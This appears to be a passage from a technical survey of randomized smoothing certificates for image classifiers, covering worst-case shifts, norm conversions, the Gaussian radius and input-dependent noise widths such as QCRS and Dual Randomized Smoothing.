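| $\|z\|_\infty^{-k}\,e^{-\|z\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}$ | ℓ∞ | $(r,r,\dots,r)$ |

Their Theorem 2 covers the first two rows, and Theorem 3 covers the last. When $k=0$, the noise in the first row is ordinary Laplace noise, and the noise in the other two is Gaussian.

The proof for the last two rows shows that $D_\delta(\lambda)$ never falls when any coordinate of the shift grows in size. If a positive first coordinate $\delta_1$ increases slightly, the shifted density $\mu_\delta$ rises to the right of the shifted input, where the first coordinate exceeds $\delta_1$, and falls to the left. Since $D_\delta(\lambda)$ adds up $\lambda\mu-\mu_\delta$ wherever this is positive, the contribution from the right shrinks and the contribution from the left grows.

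Each contributing point on the right has a mirror image in the plane where the first coordinate equals $\delta_1$. The mirror image is as far from the shifted input as the point is, so $\mu_\delta$ is the same there. It is no farther from the original input, so $\mu$ is at least as high. The mirror image therefore contributes too, and its gain cancels the loss.

The worst ℓ∞ shift therefore makes every coordinate as large as possible, which puts it at a corner of the cube. All corners are equivalent because the noise is symmetric. The reflection argument works for any density that doesn't depend on the signs of the coordinates and never increases as a coordinate grows in absolute value. This covers most of the noises in use, including those with independent coordinates. For ℓ2 shifts and spherical noise, we can rotate the shift onto an axis and make it as long as allowed.

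The ℓ1 case needs a second step, because the adversary has to divide a fixed total among the coordinates. Suppose two coordinates of the shift are $a$ and $c$, with $a<c$, and a little of the total is moved from the smaller to the larger. The integral gains at contributing points whose first coordinate is above $a$ and whose second is below $c$. It loses at those whose first coordinate is below $a$ and whose second is above $c$, and the rest do not matter. Swapping the two coordinates' offsets from the shifted input carries every losing point to a gaining one. The swap preserves the ℓ1 distance to the shifted input and does not increase the distance to the original input. The worst shift therefore puts the whole total in one coordinate.

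The theorem is correct, but its published proof has errors that this step corrects. Two inequalities point the wrong way, and the proof reflects both coordinates through the shifted input, which can move a point farther from the original input. For example, with $a=1$ and $c=2$, the reflection sends (0, 2.1), at distance 2.1 from the original input, to (2, 1.9), at distance 3.9.

The same shift is worst for every $\lambda$, so choosing a single $\lambda$ for the whole set of shifts does not weaken the bound. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dual bound is exact in this case. Symmetry also helps with discrete noise, where Lee and colleagues show that only the number of changed coordinates matters.

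### Converting a radius to another norm

With spherical noise that thins out with distance, only the Euclidean length of the shift matters. To certify another norm, one finds the longest vector in that norm's ball. For the ℓ1 norm, it is a change of $r$ to a single coordinate, with length $r$, so the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are equal. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the corner, where all $d$ coordinates change by $r$, with length

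$$\sqrt{r^2+\dots+r^2}=r\sqrt d$$

The ℓ∞ radius is therefore the ℓ2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues prove that this conversion is exact for their spherical family, so the factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the noise and not from a loose inequality.

The same reasoning applies to the ℓq norm, which is the $q$th root of the sum of the $q$th powers of the changes. The ℓq radius equals the ℓ2 radius for every $q$ up to 2, and for larger $q$ it is the ℓ2 radius divided by $d^{1/2-1/q}$. The table shows the conversions for an ℓ2 radius of 1.16, which Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives at $p=0.99$.

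| Norm | Longest shift | Radius, CIFAR-10 | Radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | One coordinate | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| ℓ2 | Any direction | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| ℓ4 | All coordinates equally | 0.156 | 0.059 |
| ℓ∞ | All coordinates equally | 0.0210 (5.4 levels) | 0.0030 (0.8 levels) |

Changing every number in a picture by 8 brightness levels is a common test of robustness on CIFAR-10. On an ImageNet picture, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the same change has a Euclidean length of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, certifying robustness to this change would take Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

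Zhang and colleagues used the conversion as their Gaussian baseline on CIFAR-10, where it certified 42% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 4 levels and 25% at 8. Neither this baseline nor their own noise gave useful ℓ∞ results on ImageNet. Smaller radii are possible there. Hong and colleagues used the Gaussian formulas to certify 34.0% of their ImageNet sample at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 34.2% at an ℓ∞ radius of one level, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

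An ℓ2 radius also gives an ℓ0 guarantee if brightness stays between 0 and 1. Changing $k$ numbers then shifts the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most $\sqrt k$, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.91 covers any change to three numbers, which is enough to change one colour pixel.

In the other direction, a guarantee for ℓ1 shifts shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when converted to ℓ2, because an ℓ2 shift of length $r$ can have an ℓ1 size of $r\sqrt d$. This affects the combined method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023). The method smooths the same network once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise, which suits ℓ1 shifts better. If the two smoothed classifiers agree, it reports the larger radius in each norm. If one abstains, it uses the other's answer and radii, and if their answers conflict, it abstains.

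In one CIFAR-10 experiment, adding uniform noise raised the average certified ℓ1 radius, counting misclassified images as zero, from 0.742 to 0.783, while the ℓ2 average stayed at 0.742. However, the larger radius protects the answer of only one of the two classifiers. A shift within that radius can change the other classifier's answer, and the combination then abstains. If the shift also brings the protected classifier's vote so close to a tie that this classifier abstains, the combination returns the other classifier's answer, which may be wrong.

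### Searching when there is no symmetry

Laplace noise with ℓ2 shifts shows what happens when the noise and the norm do not match. The table shows how long a shift must be to overturn the vote, both when it changes a single coordinate and when it is spread evenly over thousands of them. These lengths follow from the radii that Yang and colleagues list for Laplace noise.

| $p$ | One coordinate | Spread evenly |
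|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.22$b$ | 0.25$b$ |
| 0.99 | 3.91$b$ | 2.33$b$ |

The single-coordinate shift is more damaging than the even spread at $p=0.60$ but less damaging at $p=0.99$. No single test shift works for every $p$, and a shift spread over a moderate number of coordinates might be worse than both. Testing only single-coordinate shifts at $p=0.99$ would overstate the radius by at least 68%.

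When no proof identifies the worst shift, UniCR, the framework of Hong and colleagues, searches for it numerically. It starts from the "robustness boundary", the set of shifts at which the worst-case classifier is exactly tied. This boundary depends on the noise and on $p$ but not on the norm. The certified radius in any norm is the size of the smallest shift on the boundary, or equivalently the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. The search alternates between two phases.

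1. The scale phase takes a candidate direction and finds where it meets the boundary. It estimates the threshold from sampled likelihood ratios and computes the winning class's remaining share. It then finds one scale at which the share is above one half and one at which it is below, and halves the interval between them until the share is close enough to one half.
2. The direction phase looks for the direction that meets the boundary at the smallest size. It uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates moves through space, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point the group has found.

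Bisection in the scale phase works only if a vote lost at one scale is also lost at every larger scale. This condition fails for the noise with five values, but the reflection argument proves that it holds for the bell-shaped noises that Hong and colleagues tested.

The direction phase has no such guarantee. The swarm starts from the shifts that are the worst in the symmetric cases, according to theory. For ℓ∞, these shifts are equal in all coordinates, and for other norms they change a single coordinate.

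The main evidence for the method is that its radii closely match known formulas. These comparisons test the scale phase, but they hardly test whether the swarm can find a worst direction it wasn't given at the start. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 shifts, every direction gives the same answer. For Laplace noise with ℓ1 shifts and Gaussian noise with ℓ∞ shifts, the swarm starts at the worst direction.

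Sampling also adds error. By symmetry, the Gaussian ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are equal, but on handwritten digits the method's overall scores, measured as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, were 2.26 for ℓ1 and 2.20 for ℓ2. Some of the gap may come from retraining the network. A search that keeps the smallest of many noisy estimates also tends to pick those that are too small by chance, which lowers the result. Missing the worst direction raises it, so the direction of the total error is unknown.

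Hong and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10. They scaled the changes from six attacks to exactly the radius computed for each image, and none changed the classifier's answer. The two established certificates and the Gaussian ℓ∞ formula passed the same test. This is weak evidence that the radii are correct, because a trained network usually withstands shifts beyond its certified radius, so the test could easily miss a radius that is too large.

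The search takes less than 10 seconds per image on average, even at ImageNet size, which is short compared with running the network on 100,000 noisy copies. It helps to compare noises and to spot formulas that may be too conservative. But its output would be an estimate even if the sampling error in the threshold were corrected. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always strictly satisfy certified robustness, because the optimization is approximate.

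The difference matters for Pareto noise, whose independent coordinates have heavy tails. Yang and colleagues obtained an ℓ1 radius for it with what they call the differential method, which divides a shift into infinitesimal steps. For each share $q$ of votes held by the other classes, they compute $\Phi(q)$, the fastest rate at which any step can increase that share. The radius is then at least

$$\int_{1-p}^{1/2}\frac{dq}{\Phi(q)}$$

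because the vote cannot reach a tie any sooner. The effect of an infinitesimal step is linear in its direction, so the worst step lies at a vertex of the norm's unit ball. For the ℓ1 norm, this is a step in a single coordinate, and no search is needed. The result is sound but may be too small, since a real shift cannot always keep up the fastest rate.

UniCR's radius for this noise is larger than the earlier one, but only the earlier one comes with a proof. Hong and colleagues conclude that the earlier radius is not tight. They may be right, but the gap could also arise because UniCR's search missed the worst shift. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not settle the question, because it covers densities that depend on the ℓ1 norm alone, and the Pareto density does not.

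## Why does Gaussian noise need no search?

The general procedure searches for the threshold $\kappa$, the worst shift and the largest radius that passes. When the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and shifts are measured in the ℓ2 norm, a few lines of algebra give all three without a search.

### Only one direction matters

Write a noisy copy as $z=x+\varepsilon$. The density of the noise is proportional to $e^{-\|\varepsilon\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. After a shift $\delta$, the same copy arises from the noise $\varepsilon-\delta$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

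$$\ln\frac{\mu_\delta(z)}{\mu(z)}=\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2-\|\varepsilon-\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\delta\cdot\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In the log of the likelihood ratio, the squared length of the noise cancels, leaving an expression linear in $\varepsilon$. The ratio depends on the noise only through $t=\delta\cdot\varepsilon/\|\delta\|$, the component along the shift, and it rises with $t$. The worst-case classifier returns $c$ where the ratio is low, so it returns $c$ when $t$ is below some cut-off and another class otherwise. The region where it returns $c$ is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift.

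Before the shift, $t$ is a single normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, however many coordinates the input has. To return $c$ with probability $p$, the classifier needs a cut-off of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This takes the place of the search for $\kappa$. The shift moves the mean of $t$ to $\|\delta\|$, so the fixed-shift bound is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

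This bound depends on the shift only through its length and falls as the length grows. All shifts of the greatest allowed length therefore give the same, lowest bound, so there is no need to search over directions. The bound exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which gives the radius without bisection.

Take the photograph that received 95,000 of 100,000 votes, with a lower confidence bound of 0.948 and $\sigma=0.5$.

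| Length of shift | $\kappa$ | Cut-off for $t$ | Share of votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.99 | 0.81 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 3.08 | 0.81 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.81 | 51% |
| 1.0 | 3.50 | 0.81 | 35% |

A numerical search would have to find a new $\kappa$ for each shift length. Gaussian noise needs no search because the same half-space is the worst case for every shift in a given direction. Its boundary is 0.81 from the photograph, and the vote is tied when the shift moves the centre of the noise onto that boundary, so the certified radius is 0.81.

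The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates $d$. A shift of a given ℓ2 length is less noticeable in a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image produces a 56-by-56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. A network given the larger image can do this averaging itself, so it can work with four times as much noise as one given the smaller image and obtain four times the radius.

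### Why no larger ball is possible

The version with a runner-up uses two flat boundaries instead of one. Let the winning class have probability $p_A$ and its strongest rival $p_B$. The worst case for the winner is the half-space below $t=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The best case for the rival is the half-space above $t=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$, where the ratio is highest. After the shift, their shares are

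$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

They are equal when $\|\delta\|$ is $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. This is the general radius, which CERTIFY simplifies by setting $p_B=1-p_A$. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, the boundaries lie at $0.25\sigma$ and $1.28\sigma$. A shift of $0.77\sigma$ leaves both classes with 30% of the votes, and the other 39% go to the classes in the strip between the boundaries.

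Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is tight by building a classifier from this picture. Take any shift longer than the radius, in any direction, and place the two boundaries at right angles to it. Let the classifier return the winner below the lower boundary, the rival above the upper one and other classes in between. The boundaries do not cross as long as $p_A+p_B\le1$. This classifier has exactly the given probabilities around the original input, yet the rival outvotes the winner after the shift. (The construction assumes enough other classes to fill the strip without any of them exceeding $p_B$.)

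The proof works for each longer shift separately, so no method that uses only these probabilities can certify a region of any shape that reaches outside the ball. The ℓ2 norm is therefore the natural one for Gaussian noise, and the loss of a factor of $\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞ shifts follows from that.

### A second proof, through slopes

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reaches the same radius by asking how fast the vote can change as the input moves. Let $h(z)$ be 1 where the base classifier returns $c$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat h(x)$ be the average of $h(x+\varepsilon)$ over the noise, which is the share of votes for $c$. When $x$ moves in a direction $u$ of length 1, this share changes at the rate

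$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\;u\cdot\varepsilon\big]$$

Suppose the share is currently $p$. The rate is highest if $h$ is 1 on the copies with the largest $u\cdot\varepsilon$, since otherwise swapping two answers would raise it. That $h$ is again a half-space, and its rate is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. If we measure the vote by $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ instead of $\hat h$, the chain rule divides the rate by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$. The density cancels, so the new rate is at most $1/\sigma$ for every $p$.

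For the photograph, the transformed score is $\Phi^{-1}(0.948) \approx 1.63$, and a tie corresponds to 0. With $\sigma=0.5$, this score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so a tie is at least 0.81 away. If there is a runner-up, its transformed score can rise as fast as the winner's falls, so the gap between them can shrink by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the general radius.

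This is an instance of a rule that also certifies networks without noise. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a classifier's scores have a known constant, dividing the top score's lead over the runner-up by a multiple of that constant gives a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such networks, which need one run per certificate instead of thousands.

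The transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$ makes a large difference to the radius. The share $\hat h$ also has a Lipschitz constant, which the 2019 paper gives as $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for $\sigma=1$, or 1.60 for $\sigma=0.5$. Dividing the photograph's lead over one half, 0.448, by this constant gives a radius of only 0.28. Even the smallest valid constant, 0.80, gives only 0.56. The share can change quickly near one half but only slowly near 1, so a single constant for the whole range underestimates the radius when the vote is confident.

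The slope argument allows any $h$ with values between 0 and 1, so it also covers a smoothed classifier that averages the network's confidence in $c$ instead of counting votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not cover these averages, because it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

### Different widths for different coordinates

The formula survives if some coordinates receive more noise than others, as long as the widths are the same for every input. Let coordinate $i$ have noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Dividing each coordinate by its $\sigma_i$ turns the noise into ordinary Gaussian noise of width 1 and the shift into one with coordinates $\delta_i/\sigma_i$. The vote is safe if

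$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}\ <\ \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The left side is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to changes in coordinates with wider noise. The certified region is an ellipsoid, stretched along those coordinates.

Suppose half of a photograph's pixels show the background and get noise of width 1, while the other half show a panda and get noise of width 0.25. With $p=0.948$, a change to the background alone is safe up to length 1.63, and a change to the panda alone is safe up to length 0.41. A change of length 0.8 to the background and 0.3 to the panda is also safe, because its Mahalanobis distance is 1.44, within the limit of 1.63. Its ordinary length is 0.85, more than twice the radius of the largest certified ball, which the narrowest noise limits to 0.41.

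*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves the tight version of this certificate and notes that the mean of the noise doesn't matter. A constant offset moves the noisy copies of the original and the shifted input equally, so the ratio depends on the same differences as before. *ANCER* (2021) compares ellipsoids by a "proxy radius" based on their volume. In the example, a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has radius 0.81, because the geometric mean of the two widths is 0.5. This radius reflects the region's volume, but an attacker who changes only the panda can still flip the vote just beyond 0.41.

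*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) compares the vote-based ellipsoid with that of a variance-constrained certificate, which uses the average of the network's scores and how much they vary. The two ellipsoids have the same shape but are scaled by different factors. The vote-based one is larger when the network classifies almost all noisy copies correctly, even if it is not confident about them.

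### A width that depends on the input

A single $\sigma$ for all images is a compromise, because small noise limits the radius of easy images, while large noise makes difficult ones unrecognisable. Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization*, searched for the $\sigma$ that gives each CIFAR-10 image its largest radius, using a network trained with $\sigma = 0.5$. The best $\sigma$ averaged 0.84 for cars and 0.36 for cats and deer.

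It is tempting to let $\sigma$ be a function of the input and keep the formula. But the attacker's shift then changes the width as well as the centre of the noise. If the width is $\sigma_0$ at the original input and $\sigma_1$ at the shifted one, the log ratio becomes

$$d\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac{\|\varepsilon-\delta\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2}$$

The squared lengths no longer cancel, so the expression is quadratic and the worst-case classifier's regions are no longer half-spaces. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, derive the regions that replace them. If $\sigma_1$ is smaller than $\sigma_0$, the worst-case classifier returns the other classes inside a ball centred beyond the shifted input, on the line from the original input through the shifted one. If $\sigma_1$ is larger, it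 returns them everywhere outside a ball centred on the same line, but on the side of the original input away from the shifted one.

The probability that Gaussian noise lands in an off-centre ball has no closed formula, but software can compute it numerically from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared distance from a Gaussian point to a fixed point. To test one shift, one finds the ball's radius from $p$ and then computes the ball's probability under the second width.

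### Why small differences in width are fatal

The number of coordinates $d$, which had dropped out of the formula, now matters. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Random variation mostly averages out in such a sum, so the length is about $55.4\sigma$ with a standard deviation of $0.71\sigma$, or 1.3%. Reducing the width by 5% reduces the typical length by 5%, or almost four standard deviations. A classifier can therefore use the length of the noise in a single copy to identify which width produced it, and its output can depend on that width.

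The next table shows the damage for $p=0.948$ when the centre of the noise stays fixed and its width shrinks. The worst-case classifier returns the other classes on the shortest 5.2% of noise vectors at the original width.

| Reduction in width | Votes kept, $d=2$ | Votes kept, $d=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 94.7% | 80% |
| 2% | 94.6% | 52% |
| 3% | 94.5% | 23% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 0.8% |

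The change hardly matters in two dimensions, but at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a reduction of just over 2% can flip the vote even if the attacker changes no pixels. The certified radius would then be zero.

Súkeník and colleagues derive a simple inequality that shows when certification is impossible. Their table gives the smallest ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ for which this inequality does not rule out certification.

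| Images | Numbers per image | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The actual requirements are stricter than these limits. For CIFAR-10 and $p=0.999$, the exact calculation with no shift gives a minimum width ratio of 0.961 instead of 0.953, and any shift brings the minimum closer to 1. Constant noise with $\sigma=0.5$ would certify a radius of 1.5 for an image with this $p$. If the width varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires that no image within that distance has a width more than about 4% smaller.

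The limits would remain under any other proof that uses only $p$, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma is exact. Whenever the calculation fails, some classifier with the same $p$ does change its answer. The older method based on Rényi divergence fails for the same reason, because the divergence between two Gaussians of different widths grows with the dimension even when they have the same centre.

A varying width also never improves the radius for a given $\sigma_0$ and $p$. The half-space from the constant-width case is still consistent with $p$, and its boundary lies $\sigma_0\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input. Once the centre of the noise crosses that boundary, Gaussian noise of any width puts more than half of its probability on the other side. The radius therefore cannot exceed $\sigma_0\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the only possible gain is a better choice of $\sigma_0$.

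### Letting the width vary slowly

Súkeník and colleagues give a sound method for noise widths that change gradually with the input. They require the logarithm of $\sigma(x)$ to change by at most a fixed rate $\gamma$ per unit of distance, so at distance $R$ from the input, the width lies between $\sigma_0e^{-\gamma R}$ and $\sigma_0e^{\gamma R}$. They prove that one of these two extremes is always the worst case, so two noncentral chi-squared calculations are enough for each distance. The certified radius is the largest $R$ at which the probability of the other classes stays below one half in both calculations. Finding it requires a search over $R$ but not over directions.

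In the experiments, the width depends on the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images. An image far from the others gets more noise, on the theory that it probably lies far from a decision boundary. The experiments used rates of 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.01, two images whose average distances differ by 5 get widths that differ by only 5%.

The method improved modestly on constant noise. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images for base widths of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the abrupt drop in certified accuracy at the sampling ceiling. For a base width of 0.5, it was worse in general. Larger noise allows larger radii, and the width can change more over longer distances. Accuracy on unaltered images did not differ significantly. The calculation added at most 5 seconds to the 15 seconds per image, but it became numerically unstable at the size of ImageNet images. Súkeník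 and colleagues conclude that input-dependent smoothing seems to have limited potential for improving on constant noise.

### Is it sound to tune the width for each image?

Several methods choose the best $\sigma$ for each test image and then apply the constant-width formula. The most efficient is QCRS, by Kung and Chen. They observed that the radius, as a function of $\sigma$, usually rises to one peak and then falls. The curve had this shape for at most 98% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested and 90 to 93% of the ImageNet images. Bisection can therefore find the peak. Each step compares the radii at two nearby widths, using 500 noisy copies for each, and moves towards the width with the larger radius. About six steps are enough, and they add roughly 7% to the running time.

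The reported average certified radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.270 to 0.400 for a network trained with noise of 0.12, and from 0.538 to 0.658 for one trained with noise of 0.5. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.733 to 0.805 for noise of 0.5.

Each of these radii is correct for a classifier that uses the chosen $\sigma$ for every input, provided that the final count uses new noisy copies. The radii do not hold for a program that chooses $\sigma$ again for every input, including an altered one. Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample for an earlier method that does this. The base classifier in their example takes points in a plane and returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere.

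- At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps increasing the radius. With $\sigma=50$, the circle receives about one noisy copy in 8,000, and the formula gives a radius of more than 180 for class 0.
- At the origin, less noise is better. Starting from $\sigma=0.25$, the tuning reduces the width, and the answer is class 1.

The origin is 50 away from the first point, well inside its supposed radius. The certificate is correct for the classifier that uses $\sigma=50$ everywhere, which does return class 0 at the origin, but the program uses a different classifier there.

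QCRS maximizes the same quantity, so the counterexample also applies to it. In high dimensions, much smaller differences in width invalidate the proof. The QCRS search stops when its interval is narrower than 0.01, which is 4% of a width of 0.25. For a CIFAR-10 image with $p=0.99$, a 4% difference is already too large for the proof to hold. The radii are therefore not certificates for the tuned program, though this does not show that attacks on it exist for real images.

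Kung and Chen acknowledge that a deployed system may need one consistent $\sigma$, and they argue that QCRS remains sound because it can still be used that way. That is true, but the system then has the same radii as ordinary smoothing and loses the gains from tuning. When $\sigma$ is tuned for each input, the average radius over a test set combines radii from many different classifiers, so it is not comparable with the average for a single classifier.

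Their other suggestion is a memory bank, which an earlier method introduced for this purpose. The system stores a ball around every input it has certified and gives any later input inside that ball the stored answer. If a new ball would overlap with an old one, the system shrinks the new one. *ANCER* also uses memory to choose widths for each input. Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which an attacker may control, and that two devices with different histories can disagree. They also point out that the guarantee now comes from the memory rather than the Gaussian formula. CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that one could assign each a radius of 4 or 5, with almost no noise, and never see two balls overlap.

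### Two votes instead of one

The simple formula applies again if the width is constant near each input, even if it differs between distant inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states this as a theorem. If $\sigma(x)$ is constant within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the input, and the formula gives the radius $R_c$ for that width, then no shift shorter than the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$ changes the answer. The width can vary arbitrarily beyond $R_\sigma$.

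This flexibility does not depend on the choice of proof. Within the distance $R_\sigma$, the program behaves exactly like a classifier with one fixed width, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the flexibility to the slope proof and write that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma cannot provide it. The restrictions that Súkeník and colleagues found concern widths that change inside the certified ball.

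We still have to prove that the width is constant nearby, and smoothing can do this too. Dual Randomized Smoothing allows only a few widths, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and treats choosing among them as a classification problem.

1. A network called the variance estimator votes on which width to use. Its own noise has a fixed width, at least as large as the largest candidate. The Gaussian formula turns its vote into $R_\sigma$.
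2. The main classifier votes on the class, using noise of the chosen width. The Gaussian formula turns this vote into $R_c$.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of the two.

Each vote's bound fails with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the chance that either bound is wrong is at most $\alpha$, even if the two errors are related. With 10,000 unanimous copies, this split lowers the maximum radius only from $3.20\sigma$ to $3.17\sigma$.

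To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues roughly certify each training image at every candidate width, using 100 noisy copies, and label it with the width that gives the largest radius. They soften the labels to reduce the penalty for choosing a width that is nearly as good. They also add a training term that makes the estimator's choice more stable under noise, because choosing a different width for nearby inputs limits the final radius.

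The tests used denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before classification. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, uses several widths and always picks the largest one that certifies the input. "Fine-tuned" means that part of the system was trained further for that method.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
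|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed width 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed width 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

After fine-tuning, Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0. It also certifies 45% of images at radius 0.5 and 9% at 1.75, and no fixed width in the table does both. But at each radius up to 1.25, the fixed width of 0.5 certifies more images than the fine-tuned dual method, even with a classifier that wasn't fine-tuned. When both methods use the same classifier, at every radius in the table some fixed width certifies more images than the dual method.

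The pattern on ImageNet is similar. The fine-tuned dual method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for Multiscale and 64.4% and 52.4% for a fixed width of 0.5. At radius 2.0, the dual method certified 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for a fixed width of 1.0. For an application with one target radius, a well-chosen fixed width is therefore still better in most of these comparisons. The exceptions are large radii on CIFAR-10, such as 1.75, where the fine-tuned dual method certified 8.8% of images and the best fixed width 7.3%. The dual method is most useful when small and large radii both matter.

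Part of the shortfall comes from the estimator. It may choose a poor width, and when an image lies close to another that needs a different width, $R_\sigma$ is small even if the class vote is clear. The theorem also allows a different classifier for each width, so the estimator can send each image to a network trained for its noise level, and better networks improve the result. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 seconds for Multiscale. The extra time goes to running the estimator on separate noisy copies of the image, because both radii come directly from the Gaussian formula.

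## Which other noises have a formula?

With Gaussian noise, a few lines of algebra replace the searches for the threshold, the worst shift and the radius. Several other noises have formulas too. The level set method gives exact radii only for noises with spherical or cubical contours, and only as tables of numbers. The differential method of Yang and colleagues, which produced the radius for Pareto noise, covers more noises and often gives a formula.

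### The fastest possible loss of votes

As with Pareto noise, the method bounds how fast $q$, the other classes' share of the votes, can rise as the input moves in tiny steps.

Let $\mu$ be the density of the noise and $u$ a step of size 1 in the chosen norm. Moving the centre of the noise by a tiny distance $t$ in the direction $u$ multiplies the density at the noise value $\varepsilon$ by about $1+t\,s(\varepsilon)$, where $s(\varepsilon)=-u\cdot\nabla\ln\mu(\varepsilon)$. The other classes gain votes fastest if they hold the region $U$ where $s$ is highest. This is the greedy rule of the worst-classifier stage, applied to a likelihood ratio of $1+ts$. The fastest rate is

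$$G(q)=\max_{u}\ \max_{U:\ \Pr[\varepsilon\in U]=q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[s(\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1[\varepsilon\in U]\big]$$

Yang and colleagues write $\Phi$ for the rate $G$, but $\Phi$ already denotes the normal distribution function here. The worst step $u$ lies at a vertex of the norm's unit ball, which for the ℓ∞ norm means changing every coordinate by the same amount. The certified radius is at least the integral of $1/G(q)$ from $1-p$ to $\tfrac12$.

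Gaussian noise with the ℓ2 norm is a check. The slope proof already gave the rate, $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(q))/\sigma$. For the photograph with $p=0.948$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the other classes start with 5.2% of the votes and can gain at most 0.21 per unit of distance. At the tie they can gain 0.80. The first percentage point therefore takes a distance of at least 0.044, and the last takes only 0.0125. To add up all the pieces, let $c=\Phi^{-1}(1-q)$, so that $dq=-\varphi(c)\,dc$. The density $\varphi(c)$ cancels, and the integral becomes

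$$\sigma\int_0^{\Phi^{-1}(p)}dc=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

### Noise that depends on the largest coordinate

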